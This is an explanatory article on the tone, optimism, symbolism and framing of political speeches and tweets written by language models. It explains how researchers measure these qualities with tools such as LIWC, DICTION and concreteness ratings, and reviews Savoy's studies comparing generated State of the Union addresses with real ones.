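# Tone, optimism and rhetorical framing in political messages written by language models

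## Political tone and framing, and how language models come to write

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can draft a campaign speech, a tweet or a parliamentary address in a few seconds. Several researchers have measured how such drafts differ from the words of real politicians. They report that the drafts tend to be more optimistic, mention national symbols such as "America" and "freedom" more often, and use abstract words where a politician might name a town or a sum of money. The subject overlaps with both stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, and the older study of how political messages persuade.

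In *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?* (2024), the computer scientist Jacques Savoy compared real State of the Union addresses (the speech a US president gives to Congress each year) with ones written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, two models from the American company OpenAI. He found the models' addresses more optimistic, symbolic and abstract. *Could generative AI become a ghostwriter for the US president?* (2025) reports the same tendencies after adding a Chinese model, DeepSeek-v3, though that model's addresses came closest to the real ones. All three models came out between 2022 and 2024.

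Two invented passages show the kind of difference at stake. Both argue for repairing a bridge.

> Tonight we renew the promise of America. When we invest in our infrastructure, we invest in the freedom, opportunity and unity that have always carried this nation forward. Together we will build a future worthy of our children.

> The state closed the Mill Street bridge in March after inspectors found cracks in two beams. Ambulances from the east side now take eleven minutes longer to reach the hospital. Repairs will cost $14 million, and the county has $5 million.

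The first passage is so general that a president could use it in any year, and changing one word would make it about schools. The second offers no comfort, but a reporter could check every sentence in it.

### Tone, optimism, symbols and abstraction

Tone is the balance of positive and negative feeling that a text expresses. Researchers often score it with LIWC, a program that counts words from psychological word lists. Its Tone score runs from 1 to about 100, and a figure below 50 suggests a more negative text. A text can gain positive and negative words at the same time. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that when models revised essays by human writers, positive language rose by 37 to 54 per cent and negative language by 24 to 38 per cent. The revisions made the essays more emotional overall, which a count of positive words alone would not have shown.

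Politicians also differ in tone from one another and from one occasion to the next. Savoy (2026), in *Evolution of US Oral Political Language*, scored the candidates in televised presidential debates from 1960 to 2024 and found an average Tone of 52, with Donald Trump at 32 and George W. Bush at 67. Bush's score fell from 79 in the 2000 debates to 52 in the 2004 debates. Describing a language model as "more optimistic than a politician" therefore means little without specifying the politician and the occasion.

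Optimistic language dwells on success, hope and praise more than on hardship, blame and threat. Despite the name, it need not involve a forecast, so praise for last year's firefighters would count. DICTION, a program of political word lists by the communication scholar Roderick Hart, has a category for optimism, which textanalysis.info describes as language that endorses a person, group, concept or event, or highlights its positive side.

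Symbolic language consists of words for the nation, its ideals and its institutions, such as "America", "democracy" and "law". Abstract language is harder to define because scholars use the term in two senses. In the first, a word is abstract if it names something people cannot perceive. Psychologists measure this by asking people to rate words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete). In the ratings that *Distributional Measures of Semantic Abstraction* describes, "banana" scores 5.0 and "glory" 1.45. Raters agree about words at the extremes, such as "freedom" and "justice" at the abstract end, but *Beyond concreteness* notes that they disagree about words like "game" and "side". In the second sense, a word is abstract if it is general. "Vehicle" is more general than "ambulance", although people can touch both. The cheerful bridge passage is abstract in both senses because it names nothing a listener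 could see and does not refer to a particular bridge.

Symbolic and abstract language tend to rise together because words such as "freedom" are both. But "America" is a symbol that names a concrete place, while "efficiency" is abstract and has little patriotic appeal. The distinction matters for the claim about models because Savoy inferred that the generated speeches were abstract largely from their symbolic words and did not score their concreteness separately.

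Optimism can also vary independently of the other two. "Our democracy is dying, and with it the freedom this nation promised" is full of symbols but gloomy. "The Mill Street bridge reopened on Monday, six weeks early" is good news in concrete terms. DICTION allows for this by scoring optimism separately from realism, its term for language about tangible, everyday matters. Models can also describe grim subjects in the language of ideals. When Savoy (2024), in *GPT as ghostwriter at the White House*, asked GPT-3.5 for George W. Bush's 2002 address, the model described the attacks of September 11th as an assault on "our freedom, our values, and our way of life". A finding that models use more symbols therefore doesn't show that their writing is more optimistic, and each tendency has to be measured separately.

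### Framing

Framing is presenting an issue so that some aspects stand out and others recede. In the standard definition, from the political communication scholar Robert Entman's *Framing* (1993), a frame selects parts of reality and makes them salient (more noticeable, meaningful or memorable). Entman says a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy, though one text need not do all four. The sober bridge passage defines a problem (slow ambulances), gives a cause (cracked beams) and points to a remedy with a price. The cheerful passage expresses moral approval and suggests investment as a remedy, but never mentions the problem.

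A speaker can change the frame without changing the tone. "The bridge repairs will give two hundred welders good jobs" and "the bridge repairs will get your mother to hospital in time" are both positive, but the first frames the repairs as a matter of employment and the second as a matter of health. It is far easier to detect tone than framing by counting words. Entman complained that researchers often add up positive and negative statements as though they all carried equal weight, and so miss which ones an audience would notice.

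Entman's main example of framing is an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One had a certain result, and the other was a gamble with a one in three chance of saving everybody and a two in three chance of saving nobody. 72 per cent chose the certain programme when the researchers described it as saving 200 people, but 22 per cent did when they described it as letting 400 die. Both descriptions mean that 200 of the 600 survive, and the gamble also saves 200 on average.

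The result is striking but easy to overinterpret. Kahneman and Tversky gave people a short, artificial choice they had no prior view on, whereas political audiences already have loyalties and memories. Entman himself warned that finding a frame in a text does not guarantee that it influences anyone.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark) that might come next. In the first stage of training, a computer uses the function to predict each next token in enormous quantities of human writing, and adjusts the function's internal numbers to make the token that actually followed more probable. In Savoy's example, the candidates to follow "the president of the" include "United", "Senate" and "Philippines". To write a speech, the program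 selects one token, adds it to the text and runs the function again on everything so far, including the user's request, repeating these steps until the speech is complete.

How the program selects from the candidates affects the style of the result. The main control is a number called temperature, $T$. If candidate $i$ has probability $p_i$, the program draws from adjusted probabilities

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

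At $T = 1$ the probabilities stay the same. Lower values favour the candidates that were already likely. Suppose that "United" has a probability of 0.6, "Senate" 0.3 and "Philippines" 0.1. At $T = 0.5$ the formula squares each figure and rescales the results to add up to one, which gives about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. A second control, top-p, keeps just enough of the most probable candidates for their probabilities to reach a set total, and discards the rest.

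These settings differ between studies. Savoy used a temperature of 0.5 and a top-p of 0.4. In the example above, "United" alone passes 0.4, so the program would write "United" every time. Speeches generated with these settings stay close to the model's most predictable wording, so the settings may explain some of their stock phrasing. In *Decoding AI Authorship*, Alsadhan (2026) had models imitate the tweets of Trump and Barack Obama and kept the temperature at 1.0 to avoid sharpening the probabilities.

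The prompt, the text that the user supplies, matters at least as much. Every token in it affects the probabilities, so a request for a State of the Union address makes ceremonial phrases likely from the start. Savoy's prompts contained the president's name, the year, a list of topics and the real address from that year, while Alsadhan's contained little more than a name and a policy topic. Companies usually also put their own standing instructions before the user's text, and outsiders often cannot read them.

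A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue a document plausibly, but it is an unreliable assistant and may respond to a question with five more questions. Before releasing it, developers therefore adjust it towards answers that people rate highly, a step called preference training. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then tune the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. The tuning changes the probabilities of words across all sorts of requests, including requests for political speeches. If raters tend to prefer warm and agreeable answers, the tuning could also make a speech about a cracked bridge warmer. Alsadhan names RLHF as the likely source of the high Tone scores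 in the imitations, but did not compare models with and without it, so for now this is a reasonable guess.

All of this means that findings about models can go out of date. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, notes that models do not give the same answer every time or to every person, that they change frequently, and that researchers usually cannot go back and test an earlier version. A result for GPT-3.5 applies to that model under particular settings and prompts, and researchers have to test whether it holds for a later one.

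### What it takes to show persuasion

Researchers measure a message's persuasive effect by showing it to some people and not to others, asking everyone the same question, usually on a scale from 0 to 100, and subtracting the second group's average from the first's. If support for bridge repairs averages 53 among those who saw the message and 50 among those who did not, the effect is 3 points.

The difference between the two groups' averages is informative about a message's effect only if chance decides who sees the message. Suppose people who watched the governor's speech about the bridge average 64 in a survey, and people who skipped it average 48. The speech may have changed nobody's opinion, because people who watch a governor's speech tend to like the governor already. Questioning the viewers before and after the speech does not fully solve the problem, because other news that evening,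 such as a report of an ambulance stuck in traffic, may also change their opinions. Random assignment addresses both problems by spreading supporters and opponents about evenly over the two groups and exposing both groups to the same news. Apart from the message, the groups then differ only by chance, and making them four times as large roughly halves that difference.

What an experiment can show also depends on what the second group sees. Comparing a model's speech with no speech measures the combined effect of everything in it, including its arguments, facts and length. Comparing it with a speechwriter's version shows which persuades better, but not why. To learn whether optimism itself has any effect, researchers need two versions that make the same case but differ in their optimism, much as Kahneman and Tversky's two descriptions differed only in using "saved" or "die".

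Researchers can test whether language models favour talk of freedom and promise in political messages by comparing generated speeches with real ones. Testing whether such wording changes voters' minds requires randomised experiments. Models may favour this language without it changing voters' minds, if voters have heard it so often that they no longer notice it.

Whether a model's wording reaches real audiences depends on how people use it. A model may write effusively in a laboratory test, but campaign staff may cut many of the adjectives or supply the facts about Mill Street themselves. Company rules may also limit use. OpenAI warned Savoy that its policies restrict the use of its services for political campaigning. Researchers cannot randomly assign a country to have chatbots, so they mostly rely on weaker designs to study real-world effects. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically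 but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026), for instance, estimates how ChatGPT's release in November 2022 changed the emotions of online political discussion, by subtracting the change in a comparison group from the change in the group of interest. Anger fell very slightly among active conservative-leaning authors and showed no clear change among active liberal-leaning ones. Attributing even that small drop to ChatGPT requires assuming that anger in the group of interest and the comparison group would otherwise have changed in parallel.

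## How tone, symbolism and abstraction are measured in text

Most findings about the tone of generated speeches come from word-counting programs such as LIWC and DICTION. Researchers also rate single words on a scale, compare the full vocabularies of two texts, and use trained classifiers or language models to assess texts. Two studies with different methods can both report "positive" language but have measured different things.

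### LIWC and its four summary scores

Some of LIWC's word lists are grammatical, such as pronouns, and others are psychological. Savoy gives "happy", "hope" and "peace" as examples from the list of positive emotions, and "fear" and "blam\*" from the list of negative ones. The asterisk stands for any letters, so "blam\*" matches "blame", "blamed" and "blaming". Most of LIWC's scores are percentages. A blog post in LIWC's guide, for example, scores 4.20 for positive emotion because 4.2 per cent of its words are on that list.

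Studies of political language often use the program's four summary scores, each combining several word lists. Tone combines the positive and negative lists into one score. Analytic rises with articles and prepositions, which are common in formal, noun-heavy prose, and falls with pronouns, auxiliary verbs and conjunctions. Clout, a score for confidence and social standing, rises with "we" and "you" and falls with "I".

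Authentic has the most misleading name of the four. Psychologists derived it from experiments in which they induced people to be honest or deceptive, but LIWC's makers now think it has less to do with deception than with how closely people monitor what they say. Relaxed talk between friends scores high, while a speech written in advance scores low. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a generated speech is dishonest, and a real president's prepared speech would tend to score low too.

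The exact formulas are proprietary, although the guide refers users to the research articles behind them. It does disclose the last step, which turns a standardised score into a percentile from 1 to 99 using the normal curve. If a text lies $z$ standard deviations above the average, its score is

$$S = 100\,\Phi(z),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a normal distribution that falls below $z$. An average text gets 50, a text one standard deviation above average gets 84, and a text two standard deviations above gets 98. The 14 points between 84 and 98 thus cover as much ground as the 34 points between 50 and 84. This squeezing matters for the generated addresses that Savoy studied, because their Tone scores are close to the top of the scale, where a gap of one or two points can hide a sizeable difference in wording.

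LIWC also assumes that words reflect how the speaker thinks or feels, as Savoy states in the 2026 study of debates. This assumption is already doubtful for a State of the Union address, because ghostwriters draft it. For a language model, it is safest to read the scores as describing only the text. A high Clout score, for example, means that the speech contains plenty of "we" and little "I".

### Two sentences scored by hand

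A small invented word list shows how counting works and where it goes wrong. The positive words are "happy", "hope", "peace" and "great", and the negative words are "fear", "blam\*", "war" and "poverty". Here are two sentences of ten words each.

> Our war on poverty gives every family hope, not fear.

> Great, the governor promised "hope" again and the bridge closed.

The first sentence has one positive word ("hope") and three negative ones ("war", "poverty" and "fear"). It scores 10 per cent positive and 30 per cent negative, a net score of −20. The second has two positive words ("great" and "hope") and no negative ones, so its net score is +20. Any reader would say the first sentence is the more positive one. The count ignores the negation in "not fear" and scores "war on poverty" as two negative words, although the phrase names a programme meant to help people. In the second sentence,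 it scores the sarcastic "great" as positive and attributes the governor's word "hope" to the speaker.

Some of this is easy to fix. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis*, which compares several ways of scoring news headlines, describes word-counting methods that reverse an emotional word's score if it comes within three words of a negation. Under that rule, "not fear" becomes positive and the first sentence rises from −20 to zero. But the same rule would make "hope" negative in "we offer not only hope but a plan". Researchers can add "war on poverty" to the list as a single phrase if they think of it in advance. Sarcasm and quotation are much harder to handle, because the words may be the same as in a sincere speech.

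LIWC's *How It Works* accepts that such errors happen but argues that they seldom matter in a long text. Its example is "mad", which is on the anger list but can express joy, as in "he's mad for her". A happy writer will probably use other positive words and few other angry ones, so the overall score should still be right. This is a good defence against scattered errors, but it doesn't help when the same error recurs in every paragraph. A president who talks at length about a war on poverty will score as gloomy however long the speech is, and a longer speech will only make the wrong score look more precise.

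### DICTION's lists for symbolism and optimism

DICTION, Hart's program for analysing political language, has about 10,000 search words in 35 lists. *Statistical Inferences for Polarity Identification in Natural Language* (2017), which compares the common dictionaries, notes that experts chose the words by judgement.

Savoy's examples from the Symbolism list are "nation", "America", "democracy", "freedom", "peace", "law" and "government". The score is the percentage of a text's words that appear on the list. Three of the 38 words in the previous section's cheerful bridge passage ("America", "freedom" and "nation") are among these examples, which gives 7.9 per cent. The sober passage has none. A separate list, Politics, covers words such as "federal", "majority" and "Congress".

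DICTION's optimism score adds up three lists and subtracts three others:

$$\text{Optimism} = (\text{praise} + \text{satisfaction} + \text{inspiration}) - (\text{blame} + \text{hardship} + \text{denial}).$$

The denial category consists largely of words such as "not" and "nothing", so the "not" in "hope, not fear" lowers the score of a hopeful sentence. Subtracting pessimistic words from optimistic ones also hides how emotional a text is overall. A speech with 30 optimistic words and 20 pessimistic ones gets the same net count, 10, as a speech of the same length with 12 and 2.

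The best-known tests of these lists come from finance. Davis, Piger and Sedor (2006), in *Beyond the Numbers*, studied optimistic and pessimistic language in companies' earnings press releases. According to *Language Matters*, an account of the research on the investment blog Crossing Wall Street, they analysed 24,000 releases, counting words such as "best", "profitable" and "strong" as optimistic and "burden" and "setback" as pessimistic. They concluded that the wording carried information about a company's future performance that other factors did not. Demers and Vega, in *Soft Information in Earnings Announcements*, also used DICTION to measure managers' net optimism. This is decent evidence that the lists measure something real in earnings reports. It may not carry over to political messages, because a president who calls the union strong is following a convention, whereas a manager who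 writes "strong" may have seen the company's orders.

Savoy's 2024 comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with six presidents measures optimism with LIWC's emotion lists and Tone score, and symbolism with DICTION. Savoy gives "peace" as an example of both a positive emotion word in LIWC and a symbol in DICTION, so each mention of peace raises a speech's scores for both. Some of the apparent link between optimism and symbolism may come from this overlap in the word lists. The analysis is also hard to rerun with the original program, because Cleveland State University's *Introduction to Computer-Aided Content Analysis (CATA)* lists DICTION 7 as no longer available.

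### Rating words for concreteness

A list of national symbols is a poor test of abstraction because symbolic and abstract words only partly overlap. Savoy also treats the Politics list as concrete, but it includes "majority" and "power", which don't name physical things.

Concreteness ratings avoid this problem. The largest English set, which the psychologist Marc Brysbaert and colleagues published in 2014, covers about 40,000 words and expressions on the five-point scale introduced earlier. A text's score is usually the average over the words that have a rating:

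$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i,$$

where $c_i$ is the rating of the $i$th rated word and $N$ is the number of such words. A text consisting only of "banana" (5.0) and "glory" (1.45) would score about 3.2. This approach tests abstraction directly, because the raters judged the very property at issue. It also allows a researcher to remove the symbols from both sets of speeches and check whether the remaining words still differ.

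People rated the concreteness of words in isolation, so metaphors common in political speeches, such as "a beacon for the world" and "a bridge to the future", score as more concrete than they are. The ratings may also omit names and figures, such as "Mill Street" and "$14 million", because these are not ordinary dictionary words. A fair test of whether models write vaguely would therefore count names, dates and amounts alongside the concreteness average.

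### Comparing whole vocabularies

Other methods ignore what the words mean and ask how similar two texts are overall. Savoy uses intertextual distance, a measure from the French political scientist Dominique Labbé. Let $n_A$ and $n_B$ be the lengths of texts A and B in words, with B the longer, and let $f_{i,A}$ and $f_{i,B}$ be the number of times that word $i$ occurs in each. The method first shrinks B's counts to A's length and then adds up the differences:

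$$D(A,B) = \frac{\sum_i \left| f_{i,A} - f_{i,B}\,\dfrac{n_A}{n_B} \right|}{2\,n_A}.$$

The result is 0 if the two texts use every word in the same proportion and 1 if they have no words in common. As an example, let A be "We repair the bridge" and B be "We love the nation and we love freedom". B is twice as long, so its counts are halved:

| Word | Count in A | Count in B | B's count, halved | Difference |
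|---|---|---|---|---|
| we | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| the | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| repair | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| bridge | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| love | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| nation | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| and | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| freedom | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The differences add up to 5, and dividing by twice the length of A gives 5/8, or 0.625. Replacing "freedom" with "tyranny" throughout would give the same figure. Intertextual distance can show that generated speeches differ from real ones, but researchers need the word lists to find out whether tone contributes to the difference.

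The shrinking step doesn't fully remove the effect of length. A word that occurs once in a text ten times as long counts as a tenth of an occurrence after shrinking, but the short text must contain it once or not at all, so two samples from the same speaker will still appear to differ. The generated addresses in Savoy's 2024 study are roughly a tenth as long as the real ones, so he had each model write ten drafts of every address and pooled them for the distance calculation. Pooling evens out the lengths, but ten drafts of one speech are repetitive. The pooled GPT-4o texts for Ronald Reagan contain 1,221 different words, while Reagan's own addresses contain 3,384 despite being shorter in total. Some of the distance between model and president may therefore come from the repetition.

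### Perplexity

Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A researcher runs the text through the model, notes the probability $p_i$ that it assigned to each of the $N$ tokens that actually came next, and calculates

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right).$$

If a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 to the three tokens of a text, the text's perplexity is 4, which means that the average uncertainty per token equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens. Stock phrases lower perplexity, and unusual phrases raise it.

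Perplexity depends on which model scores the text. Alsadhan used GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model with 774 million parameters, partly because it had not generated any of the tweets under study. But GPT-2 assigns low probability to names and events that came after its release, and a human tweet about the news probably contains more of these than a generated tweet about health care in general. In a text of 16 words, much of the score also comes from the opening, where the model has almost no context. Perplexity was still the most useful single feature for separating human from generated text in Alsadhan's study. It is not directly related to tone, because gloomy and cheerful clichés are equally predictable.

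### Classifiers and language models as judges

A classifier is a program that learns to sort texts from examples that people have labelled. Alsadhan trained two kinds to separate real from generated writing. One was BERT, a small language model that works on the raw text. The other was XGBoost, which builds many simple decision trees. Alsadhan ran XGBoost both on word counts and on a small set of measurements such as perplexity and the LIWC scores. To check that the classifiers had learned something general, Alsadhan divided the data into five parts and repeated the training five times, each time testing on a different part that had been held back. XGBoost with just eight measurements was about as accurate as BERT.

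High accuracy shows that the two sets of texts differ, but the difference may be trivial. If the real tweets are about golf and the generated ones about taxes, a classifier can tell them apart by topic rather than style, so Alsadhan tried to match the topics. Classifiers also work less well on unfamiliar text. Savoy reports from earlier studies that detectors trained on one kind of text recognised generated answers 95 to 98 per cent of the time, but that accuracy fell to between 28 and 60 per cent when the material was new or someone had added misspellings. The detectors needed at least 1,000 letters to do well, far more than a tweet contains.

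A classifier can also learn categories that are hard to define with word lists. *Blameocracy* (2025) trained one to label politicians' tweets as blame, credit or neither, according to whether they tied a political action to a bad or a good outcome. Blame went mostly with anger and credit mostly with optimism, but the correlations with plain positive and negative sentiment were limited. The classifier was therefore measuring something closer to the diagnosis of causes that Entman counts as part of framing. Some of the phrases that best marked the categories are specific to a time and party. "Trump administration" signalled blame among Democrats and "southern border" signalled blame among Republicans, while "will help" signalled credit in both parties. Such a classifier could miss blame in a generated speech that avoids naming opponents.

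Researchers can also ask a language model to rate a passage, for instance from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), instead of training a classifier. The model processes the whole sentence, so it may recognise that "great" is sarcastic or that a "war on poverty" is a welfare policy. But its rating may change with the wording of the request or the next version of the model, whereas a word list produces the same score every time.

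Language models, like word lists, can mistake a word's associations for the tone of a statement. *To Labor is Not to Suffer* (Chen, Karimi and colleagues, 2025) found that models often labelled neutral statements as positive or negative because they associated a word or situation with an emotion. For example, a model might label a plain statement that someone works long shifts as negative. The study tested models available by 2025, and newer ones may do better. Another problem could arise when one model rates another's writing. If similar training has made both models favour warm language, the rater might treat warmth as neutral and understate the difference from human writing. Having people rate at least a sample of the texts would show whether this happens.

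### Short texts, genre and chance

Percentages become erratic in short texts. In a 25-word tweet that the World Happiness Report (2022) uses as an example, the single word "anxiety" produces an anxiety score of 4 per cent. The tweets that Alsadhan collected from Donald Trump and Barack Obama average 18 and 15 words, so one word shifts the percentage by about 6 points. The World Happiness Report also describes one remedy for tweets, which is to count the share that contain at least one emotional word. LIWC leaves some summary scores blank if a text is too short to support them.

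In Alsadhan's data, Trump's real tweets and Obama's have the same median Tone, 20.23. Two politicians with such different styles are unlikely to agree to two decimal places. The most likely explanation is that many tweets by both men contain no positive or negative words from the lists, and that the formula gives all such tweets the same score. If so, a score that looks rather negative may only reflect a lack of emotional words, and a single "proud" could move a tweet from the bottom of the scale to near the top. Consistent with this, the middle half of each man's tweets spans more than 75 points of Tone. A generated tweet with a much higher Tone may therefore differ from a real one by only a word or two.

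Vocabulary measures change with the length of a text. The type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total number of words, falls as a text gets longer because more of its words are repetitions. A short generated speech would therefore appear to have a richer vocabulary than a long real one simply because it is shorter. In the earlier study of GPT-3.5, Savoy corrected for this by calculating the ratio for blocks of 2,000 tokens and averaging the results.

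Scores also depend on genre, so a comparison is informative only if both sets of texts are of the same kind, as Savoy's real and generated addresses are. He cautions that Trump's formal speeches, which ghostwriters prepared, differ significantly from his interviews and tweets. Topic also affects scores. George W. Bush's addresses have the highest share of negative words among the six presidents, which Savoy attributes to the Iraq war and terrorism. Generated addresses that leave out the war will seem more optimistic even if their tone on other subjects is no more positive. The dictionaries also suit some fields better than others, and *Statistical Inferences for Polarity Identification in Natural Language* concludes that there is no single right one.

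Statistical tests don't remove these problems and can introduce new ones. If a researcher compares 100 word lists across two sets of texts that do not really differ, about five will pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. Alsadhan calculated every LIWC category, then focused on those that varied in a consistent and interpretable way. This keeps a paper readable but favours chance differences that look neat. With thousands of tweets, even tiny differences become statistically significant. The median Analytic score was 80.96 for Obama's real tweets and 80.20 for imitations by Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a statistically significant difference that no reader would notice.

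Savoy uses a stricter significance threshold of 1 per cent, but tests differences in word frequency as though each word were chosen independently. A speaker who has just said "freedom" is likely to say it again, and ten drafts from the same prompt are far from independent. Both facts make the results look more certain than they are. The biggest gaps, such as the one in positive words, appear in comparisons with all six presidents and would probably survive a more cautious test, but I would not rely on the small ones.

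### Agreement with human readers

A word count is reliable in the sense that it always gives the same text the same score, but it is valid only if it measures what it is meant to. Hunter and Grant, in *Is LIWC reliable, efficient and effective*, describe a tension between reliability and validity. LIWC is designed to capture both the form and the function of words, while critics of automated analysis say it misses nuance that close manual reading can catch. Researchers usually check validity by having people rate a sample of texts and testing whether the program's scores correlate with theirs.

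Word lists have a mixed record of matching human ratings. *GPT is an effective tool for multilingual psychological text analysis* reports a test of the NRC lexicon, a widely used set of emotion word lists, on news headlines. The lexicon's scores for anger, fear, joy and sadness correlated significantly with human ratings, but its scores for trust, surprise, disgust and anticipation did not. The study also compared GPT's ratings with those of humans and, as its title indicates, favoured GPT. Headlines are short, though, which makes them a hard test for any method that counts words.

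Cambridge Judge Business School's *How politics can distort the analysis of sentiment on Twitter* describes a comparison of LIWC with the NRC lexicon on tweets by people of different ages. With both methods, tweets became more positive up to the age of 50. Positivity then dropped sharply according to LIWC but kept rising until 65 according to NRC. Most of the disagreement came from political words. People often use words such as "justice" and "democracy" to criticise a situation or express worry about it, so a list that counts these words as positive will score complaints as positive. The same error can affect measurements of optimism in generated speeches, because those speeches are full of such words.

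Some researchers have people rate words while the word lists are still being built. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* uses word lists to measure two ways of talking about honesty, one that appeals to sincere belief and one that appeals to facts, in 4.5 million tweets by members of the US Congress. The team started with a few seed words, expanded them by computer, pruned the results, and asked 51 people to rate how well each word represented the two ideas. They kept only the words rated as significantly more typical of one idea than of the other. *Sentiment analysis of political communication* likewise combines a dictionary with crowdcoding, in which many people recruited online rate the material. Approval of single words is still weaker evidence than agreement on whole passages, because context can change what a word conveys, as in "war on poverty".

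Savoy's 2024 study and Alsadhan's both relied on automatic scores and did not have people rate the same texts for tone. Their figures are good evidence of which words the models used. Listeners would plausibly also hear the generated speeches as more optimistic, at least where the gaps in scores are large, but confirming this would require ratings from people who did not know which speeches were real.

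## Generated State of the Union addresses compared with real ones

Much of the evidence that language models write more optimistically than politicians comes from three studies in which Savoy compared generated State of the Union addresses with real ones. The studies covered GPT-3.5 first, then GPT-4o, and finally DeepSeek-v3. There is strong evidence that these models favoured positive words, weaker evidence on symbolic words, and hardly any on abstract words.

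### GPT-3.5 and four presidents

In the earliest study, from November 2024, Savoy asked GPT-3.5 to write 31 addresses in the names of Ronald Reagan, Bill Clinton, George W. Bush and Barack Obama. He gave the model famous speeches by each president as examples, but never a State of the Union address. One prompt supplied a Reagan speech from 1984 and asked for the 1985 address in Reagan's style. The model therefore had an example of his style but little information about what had happened that year.

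Positive words made up 4.67 per cent of the text GPT-3.5 generated. In the real addresses of six presidents (Savoy included Trump and Biden here), the share ranged from 2.78 per cent for Obama to 3.78 per cent for Bush. GPT-3.5 also used slightly fewer negative words than any of the presidents (0.95 per cent, against a lowest presidential figure of 0.97 per cent). The gap was wider for words on DICTION's blame list, which made up 0.20 per cent of the model's text and at least 0.39 per cent of each president's.

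The result for symbolic words was less clear. GPT-3.5 scored 4.40 per cent on the Symbolism list, well above Obama's 3.16 but close to Trump's 4.43, and the difference from Bush's 4.10 was not statistically significant. On this evidence, the model's use of symbolic words was at the upper end of the range for these presidents.

Savoy nevertheless described the model's tone as "neutral", meaning that the speeches took no divisive position and seldom mentioned a particular place or person, so they read like a report. A speech can be neutral in that sense and still be full of positive words, because hardly anyone would object to a phrase like "our shared commitment to a brighter future".

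The best evidence for this blandness is a list of each writer's characteristic words. Savoy compared how often a writer used a word with how often one would expect it from the whole collection of speeches. If the word makes up a share $p$ of the collection, and the writer's part of it is $n$ words long, the expected count is $np$. With an actual count of $f$, the word's score is

$$Z = \frac{f - np}{\sqrt{np(1-p)}}.$$

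Suppose "commitment" makes up 0.06 per cent of the words in a collection, and one writer's part of it is 10,000 words long. The expected count is 6. If the writer used the word 30 times, $Z$ is about 9.8, far above Savoy's suggested threshold of 3 for overuse.

Reagan's top ten words include "Soviet", "defense" and "spending", while the model's list for Reagan includes "principle", "commitment" and "unwavering". Bush's real list is almost entirely about terrorism and Iraq. The model's list for Bush includes "terrorism" and "Iraqi", but also "adversity", "resolve" and "resilience". Obama's real list includes "job", "kid" and "college", as well as "why" and "how", which people use when explaining something. The model's list for Obama has none of these five words and instead includes "investing", "affordable" and "journey".

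The generated text also contained fewer proper names, which made up 2.8 per cent of it, compared with between 3.5 and 6.5 per cent of the presidents' addresses. This is only a rough guide to how specific a speech is, because the count includes "America" and "Congress", which Trump in particular repeated often.

### GPT-4o, DeepSeek-v3 and six presidents

Savoy (2025), in *How effective is OpenAI to write speeches for the US president?*, extended the comparison to GPT-4o and to generated versions of Trump's and Biden's addresses. The article was published in *Glottometrics*, and Savoy's December 2024 preprint has the same results. The prompts provided much more material than in the earlier comparison. Each contained the real address from that year and a list of topics, such as deregulation, reduced taxes, small government, education and security.

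Savoy generated ten versions of each address at a temperature of 0.5, or 370 drafts per model: 80 each for Clinton and Obama, 70 each for Reagan and Bush, 40 for Trump and 30 for Biden. He compared them with 38 real addresses. Eight of those are Bush's, so one of Bush's addresses seems to have no generated version.

| Measure | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4o | Presidents' average | Range across the six presidents |
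|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words | 7.34% | 7.21% | 4.33% | 3.33–4.99% |
| Negative words | 1.27% | 0.99% | 2.11% | 1.62–3.09% |
| Tone | 96.8 | 98.3 | 66.8 | 56.2–78.6 |
| Symbolism | 5.24% | 5.37% | 3.76% | 3.16–4.43% |
| "We", "us", "our" | 6.93% | 8.30% | 4.22% | 3.33–4.45% |
| Achievement | 5.51% | 4.36% | 2.78% | 2.09–3.08% |
| Politics | 3.94% | 5.40% | 3.69% | 3.10–4.19% |
| Authenticity | 15.3 | 9.7 | 31.5 | 22.8–40.0 |

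Presidents used about two positive words for every negative one. GPT-3.5 used nearly six and GPT-4o about seven. GPT-4o's higher Tone score came entirely from using fewer negative words, since its share of positive words was slightly lower than GPT-3.5's.

The Tone scores understate the gap because LIWC compresses differences near the top of its scale. Converting the averages back into standard deviations gives roughly 0.2 for Biden, the least positive president, 0.8 for Reagan, the most positive, and 1.9 for GPT-3.5. These figures are approximate because each average combines the scores of many speeches. Even so, the difference between Reagan and GPT-3.5 is larger than the difference between Biden and Reagan, and GPT-4o is even more positive.

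Some other tendencies that Savoy reports hold for only one of the two models. GPT-3.5's share of political words was lower than Bush's. GPT-4o's sentences averaged 20.0 words, barely longer than the presidents' 19.5 and shorter than Reagan's or Clinton's. Both models used longer words than the presidents. Words of six letters or more made up about 38 per cent of GPT-4o's text and 29 per cent of the presidents'. The subject matter may partly explain this, as "America", "nation" and "freedom" all count as long.

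Neither model used "he" or "she" at a measurable rate. Savoy attributes this to the difficulty of tracking whom a pronoun refers to. A simpler explanation is that the models did not tell stories about individuals. Presidents since Reagan have regularly introduced guests in the gallery and recounted what they did, which calls for many of these pronouns.

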